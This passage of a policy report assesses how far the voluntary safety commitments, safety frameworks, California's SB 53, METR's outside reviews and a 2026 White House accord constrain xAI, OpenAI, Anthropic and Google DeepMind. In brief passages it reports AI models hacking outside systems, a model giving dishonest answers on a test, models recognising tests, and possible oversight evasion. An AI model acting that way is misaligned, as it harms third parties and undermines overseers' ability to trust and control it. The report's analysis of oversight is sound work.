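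One of the two remaining differences is that xAI appears to have no team working on existential risk. None of the four companies has a convincing plan for controlling superintelligence, but the other three have people who could notice if their company's approach were failing. xAI may have such people without disclosing it, though it has had several chances to mention them.

The other difference is who can object. OpenAI's safety committee has twice asked for models to be delayed. Anthropic's researchers say publicly that the company has no plan for superintelligence, and have kept their jobs. Google DeepMind staff signed the July letter on pacing, while Mowshowitz found xAI conspicuously missing from it. xAI's attitude to danger can change as quickly as Musk's did between April and August 2026.

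These differences help explain why much the same pressures have produced worse results at xAI, which has the weakest safeguards of the four companies. The other companies' safeguards depend on arrangements that they could lose. OpenAI's executives can already overrule its advisory group, a large enough majority of Anthropic's stockholders can change its trust, and safety researchers can resign.

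## What voluntary commitments have and have not changed

Much of the public's protection from these companies' mistakes depends on promises that the companies made voluntarily and can withdraw. These promises have led all four companies to adopt safety frameworks and publish system cards for at least some models. There is much less evidence that a company has kept a promise when doing so would have meant losing its competitive position. The laws passed since then seem to have done more to get these documents published on time than to improve their content, while outside reviewers have revealed facts that a company's own report left vague.

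### Scoring the White House commitments

The most detailed check on any of these promises is the 2025 study of the White House commitments, which leaves out xAI because the company never signed them. Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, each tied to a phrase in the original text. For the promise to guard model weights, for example, they asked whether a company describes its security for the weights, has a programme for detecting disloyal insiders, and gives access only to staff who need it.

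The researchers scored 16 companies on the 30 questions, which made 480 scores. They accepted only documents that the companies had released by the end of 2024, and ignored leaks and press reports. Two researchers scored every item separately and had to support each score with a quotation. They agreed on 363 of the 480, or about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement came from the wording of the promises, since it is hard to say what would count as "protecting children", for instance.

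OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, or 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple, which signed a year after the first group, came last with 13%. The average was 53%.

| Commitment | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Average of all 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 100% | 100% | 67% | 35% |
| Sharing information about risks | 100% | 100% | 75% | 53% |
| Security of model weights | 67% | 67% | 33% | 23% |
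| Rewards for reporting flaws | 100% | 100% | 50% | 34% |
| Watermarks and similar labels | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| Public reports on models | 71% | 100% | 86% | 64% |
| Research on harm to society | 75% | 50% | 100% | 55% |
| AI for society's great challenges | 67% | 0% | 67% | 35% |

OpenAI leads Anthropic by one point because of the last row, which covers work such as cancer research and teaching people about AI. Without that row, Anthropic would have 24 points out of 27 and OpenAI 23. That ranking is probably better for a reader interested in catastrophic risk.

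Security of model weights was the weakest area. The study gives the average as 17% in one place and 23% in another, entirely because Palantir scores zero in the first count and full marks in the second. Both figures are low for a safeguard that also protects the companies' most valuable property. The average for watermarks is high partly because companies that make no images or sound passed automatically.

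Only Google and Inflection earned the point for giving their trust and safety teams real resources or authority. OpenAI did not earn it, which fits Jan Leike's complaint in 2024 that his safety team had struggled to get computing power.

A score based on public evidence can easily understate what a company does, because a zero means only that the researchers found no adequate document. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reports, required companies to publish anything. A company with strong security may have good reason not to describe it, and it may not be free to disclose what it has shared with a government.

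The method can also make a company look better than it is. The researchers gave credit for any constructive step that met a minimum standard, even if the company contradicted it elsewhere. Meta got its point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there.

None of these scores shows whether the commitments changed anything. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed that September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early group's business practices already fitted the promises better. If so, OpenAI and Anthropic may have signed because they were already doing most of what they promised. The White House set up no mechanism to monitor the promises, so nobody recorded what each company had done beforehand. Wang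 and colleagues recommend that signatories report after about six months on what they did for each commitment, especially what they would not have done otherwise. They praise Anthropic for a web page that matches each of its promises to its actions, but a company's own list of actions doesn't show whether the commitments caused them.

### Seoul, company by company

The Seoul commitments are easier to test because their main duty, publishing a safety framework, had a deadline. Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind published its first version four days before the Seoul summit. Only xAI wrote its first framework after signing, so the agreement cannot have caused the other three companies to start theirs, though it may have kept them from abandoning them.

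| Duty | xAI | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework by February 2025 | Draft on time; finished version on 20 August | Met early | Met early | Met early |
| Say what level of risk is intolerable | Two numbers from August 2025 to June 2026; none now | Mostly in words | Mostly in words | In words |
| Refuse to develop or release a model above that level | Promised, but with no level stated | Promised in part, with a competitor clause | Promised until February 2026; now depends on rivals | Covers release; no recorded rule for halting training |

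Judged only on the date, three companies kept the promise and xAI partly kept it. The second and third rows reflect less well on all four. The signatories had agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, but thresholds defined in words leave a lot of room for argument.

On a strict reading of their commitments, none of the four companies now combines a defined limit with an unconditional promise to stop there. xAI promises unconditionally to stop but has not defined the limit at which it would do so. Anthropic has defined limits, but what it does on reaching them depends partly on its competitors.

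Anthropic can reasonably say that it complied, because the Seoul text allows changes that a company explains in public. But if a company may rewrite its pause pledge whenever it publishes its reasons, the pledge commits it to little more than giving reasons. That has some value, since critics could see exactly what Anthropic gave up, but it would not stop a dangerous model.

### xAI before and after California's law

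xAI provides a rough test of what a law adds, because it missed a deadline of its own and then faced one set by California. SB 53 came into force on 1 January 2026. xAI (2025) dated its next framework 30 December, two days before, and declared near the top that the document complied with the new law.

The test is imperfect. xAI already had a finished policy by then, so the law prompted a revision rather than a first publication. xAI had also signed the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice that summer, and the code calls for a framework, so even the August version may have been partly a response to legislation. Still, xAI met California's deadline after missing its own by three months.

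SB 53 requires developers to address the dangers of models that only their staff use, and xAI's new framework also added a review of catastrophic risks "like oversight evasion" before a model is used extensively inside the company. The review is useful, given what happened inside OpenAI the following summer. The two numerical limits, on dishonesty and on forbidden questions about biology and chemistry, did not change.

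Much of the rest of the framework commits xAI to very little. It lists four kinds of information that xAI "may" publish, including the results of reviewing whether the company follows its own policy and the share of its code that its models write. xAI would share test results with "relevant audiences", which need not include the public. If it learns of an imminent catastrophe, it "may" contact law enforcement, cut off the users involved, temporarily shut down the system and examine the causes afterwards. These steps are sensible, but xAI could take none of them and still follow the framework.

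The same file contains a summary of Grok's training data, which a separate California law requires. xAI provided the summary even though it was suing to overturn that law. It disclosed that the data came from the public internet, other companies, users, contractors and its own systems, and totaled "trillions to tens of trillions" of tokens, the fragments of text on which models train. This is too general to help an author find out whether Grok learned from a particular book.

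SB 53 had been in force for six months when xAI deleted both numerical limits. The law is probably why xAI's framework came out on time and covers a few more subjects. It did not make xAI's limits any stricter, and it may have given xAI a reason to delete them, since California can fine a developer for departing from its own framework.

How far SB 53 binds companies depends on what California's attorney general could prove. In 2025, xAI's coding model gave dishonest answers in 71.9% of cases on the MASK test. If xAI released a model with the same result under its December framework, the attorney general could cite the framework's 50% limit, though xAI would reply that the policy let benefits outweigh a bad result. Under the June framework, the state would have to show that xAI had not really found the risks acceptable, which depends on the company's state of mind.

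California and the European Commission opened investigations of xAI in January 2026 over Grok's sexualised images, so those cases are a poor guide to how either would enforce the duties on catastrophic risk. California's duty to report critical incidents may also cover less than its name implies, because the law defines such incidents largely by death, injury or a markedly higher risk of catastrophe. If an AI agent stole test answers from another company, that might not qualify.

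### What outside reviewers found at Anthropic

If promises and disclosure laws reveal little about what a company does internally, outsiders have to inspect it directly. Anthropic has let METR do this several times in 2026, with growing access.

The early reviews were limited. In its February Risk Report, Anthropic assessed whether its models could automate research. METR noted that this assessment rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees, because most of the tests had become too easy for the models. METR (2026) published an original and an updated review that May, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines of the second, a modest but real effect of outside review on a company's account of its own risks.

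In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) later examined the part of the August report on models acting against their developers' wishes. They worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic did not use its right to veto publication or redact any part of the review, but readers had to rely on it not to do so.

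The review of Anthropic's research speed went much deeper. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to it for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. It held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. The review began a month before Amodei promised to admit embedded evaluators and is the closest thing so far to a trial of that idea.

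Its most useful product was a comparison of the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report, which nobody outside could have made. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less confident private version, in which Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but added that it was "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from the private figures and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

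The public sentence was true, but it would have been just as true if the figure had been 1.2. Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration is two, so readers needed to know how close the company was to it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is candid about other limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, but it softens the one number that would oblige the company to act.

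METR's own estimate was imprecise. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said they would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. On Anthropic's main index of test scores, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, and other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to AI, a figure it called a subjective judgement. The outside review showed readers how large the uncertainty was, and that the company's threshold lay well inside the range of plausible estimates.

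Soon after METR published its findings, Ajeya Cotra compared them with Anthropic's policy and concluded, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), that the company had already crossed its threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. Her piece appeared on 6 November, and Anthropic declared the threshold met four days later. The company had already warned investors that this might be imminent, so METR may not have changed Anthropic's mind, but for once outsiders could reach such a conclusion before the company announced it.

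Readers still had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", as METR acknowledged, because Anthropic had redacted most of the key evidence. METR could say where a redaction mattered to its conclusions, but not what had been removed. It worked from records and interviews, and neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, according to Brinsa. This is a better excuse than most, because if the danger is that AI research is accelerating beyond anyone's control, publishing ways to speed it up would make the danger worse. But a company could use the same argument to withhold almost any embarrassing fact about how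 quickly it is moving, and Anthropic decides when the argument applies. A government inspector who could read the whole file would solve this problem without giving rivals any information.

All of this depends on Anthropic agreeing to be examined. METR and Redwood Research did comparable work on OpenAI's Hugging Face attack, within dates OpenAI chose. xAI has not named the outsiders who tested Grok's hacking skills.

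### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The latest voluntary commitments, in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, would bring outside checks to all four companies. President Trump and six companies signed the accord on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the company signatories as Musk for xAI, Amodei for Anthropic, Pichai for Google, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the heads of Meta and Nvidia. xAI was missing from the White House lists of 2023 and 2024 but joined this accord at the start.

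The accord asks each company for four layers of control:

1. internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training as well as in use, and that keep them from hacking into other systems;
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the faults it finds;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same thing;
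4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

In one respect this goes beyond Seoul, which let companies judge their own results. The summer's break-ins plainly influenced the wording about hacking. But the accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility. On the same day, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An internal team of the kind the accord describes would have had to deal with such dismissals.

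The accord originally had no deadlines. Officials and the signatories agreed on some at a meeting on 3 December, with SpaceX now taking part as xAI's owner. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company will form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce how it plans to put the controls in place by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same date.

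Setting dates is a clear improvement on the 2023 commitments, and anyone will be able to see in January whether xAI has an auditor. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company that signs a contract on 30 December will have met its deadline even if the first audit takes two years. The auditors also report to a committee of the company's own board, so the public may learn only that an audit took place.

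The board committee would matter most at xAI, whose framework names nobody who can halt a release, but independence will also be hardest to achieve there. Musk controls the shares that elect a majority of SpaceX's directors, so a committee member who blocked a Grok release would be defying the person who could decline to re-elect them. The same clause of the accord could produce a much stronger committee at Anthropic, where the members of the Long-Term Benefit Trust can choose directors but have no financial stake in the company.

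A promise made to this government may also not be entirely voluntary. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend a model in June, and all four companies have had contracts with the Pentagon. A signatory that ignored the accord would risk angering an administration that can seriously harm its business. That pressure could make the companies keep their word, but it depends on how much the president cares about the accord in any given month. It also allows for favouritism, which a law with fixed duties and a right of appeal would make harder.

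### Does good practice spread?

Amodei supports voluntary action because he expects a "race to the top" to spread good practice from one company to its rivals, without relying on governments. The history of safety frameworks supports him. After Anthropic published one, OpenAI followed within three months and Google DeepMind within eight. Sixteen companies promised at Seoul to do the same, and California then made publishing a framework a legal requirement. xAI's recent model cards also include tests that its rivals ran first. Outside evaluation may be moving from voluntary practice to law too, since a bill in Congress would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

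Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, however, each weakened their pledges to pause. Anthropic's reason was that a pause would leave the least careful developers in front. That worry is hard to reconcile with Amodei's theory that rivals copy good practice, because if they reliably did, the least careful developers would become more careful too.

Both patterns make sense if companies copy measures that are easy to adopt and easy for outsiders to see. A framework takes some staff time to write, and a job applicant can read it in an evening. A company that halts training may lose its lead. The White House study found a similar split. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which is also good marketing, but only five reported their safety tests.

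A commitment's visibility matters as much as what the company gives up to keep it. Recruits and customers can reward a company only for conduct they can see, and they can't see how hard its testers tried or whether its managers overruled them. Embedded evaluators could extend Amodei's race to the top to those practices, if they are free to publish and rival companies let them in too. Even then, the race might not reward a company for keeping a promise to stop development, because a customer who admires it for pausing may still buy a better model from a rival that didn't.

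### The chemical industry's experiment

The chemical industry promised to behave better after a scare long before AI companies did. In 1984 a leak of poisonous gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme it launched in the United States in 1988. Members had to adopt principles and codes on matters such as pollution and plant safety. For its first decade or so, the programme had no outside checks and no explicit penalties for members that fell short.

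Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested it in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They compared toxic emissions from members' factories with those from chemical companies outside the programme, allowing for each plant's size and the kind of work it did. Members improved more slowly than non-members.

Members may still have cut their emissions. If outsiders cut theirs by 40% and members by 30%, each member could truthfully advertise a large reduction, and only the comparison would show that the programme deserved no credit for it. Similarly, AI companies' system cards have grown longer and their tests better since 2023, but this does not by itself show that voluntary commitments caused the improvement. King and Lenox attributed the members' slower progress to the lack of sanctions, which let companies join for the good name and leave the expense to others. The association later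 required members to obtain certification from outside auditors, and the White House accord now calls for roughly the same step from AI companies.

The parallel with the chemical industry is imperfect. Hundreds of companies make chemicals, so a careless one could go unnoticed, whereas journalists and rivals watch the four AI developers closely. Several of those developers' leaders also say that their product could kill everyone, including them, which gives them a stronger motive to be careful than most chemical executives had.

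King and Lenox could do their study only because a 1986 law required factories, whether or not they had joined any programme, to report each plant's toxic emissions every year. No comparable requirement exists for AI. Companies choose their own tests, change them between models and decide which failures to announce. California collects reports of critical incidents, but the law has the state publish them only as anonymised totals, so researchers could not use them to tell whether companies that signed commitments behaved better than those that did not.
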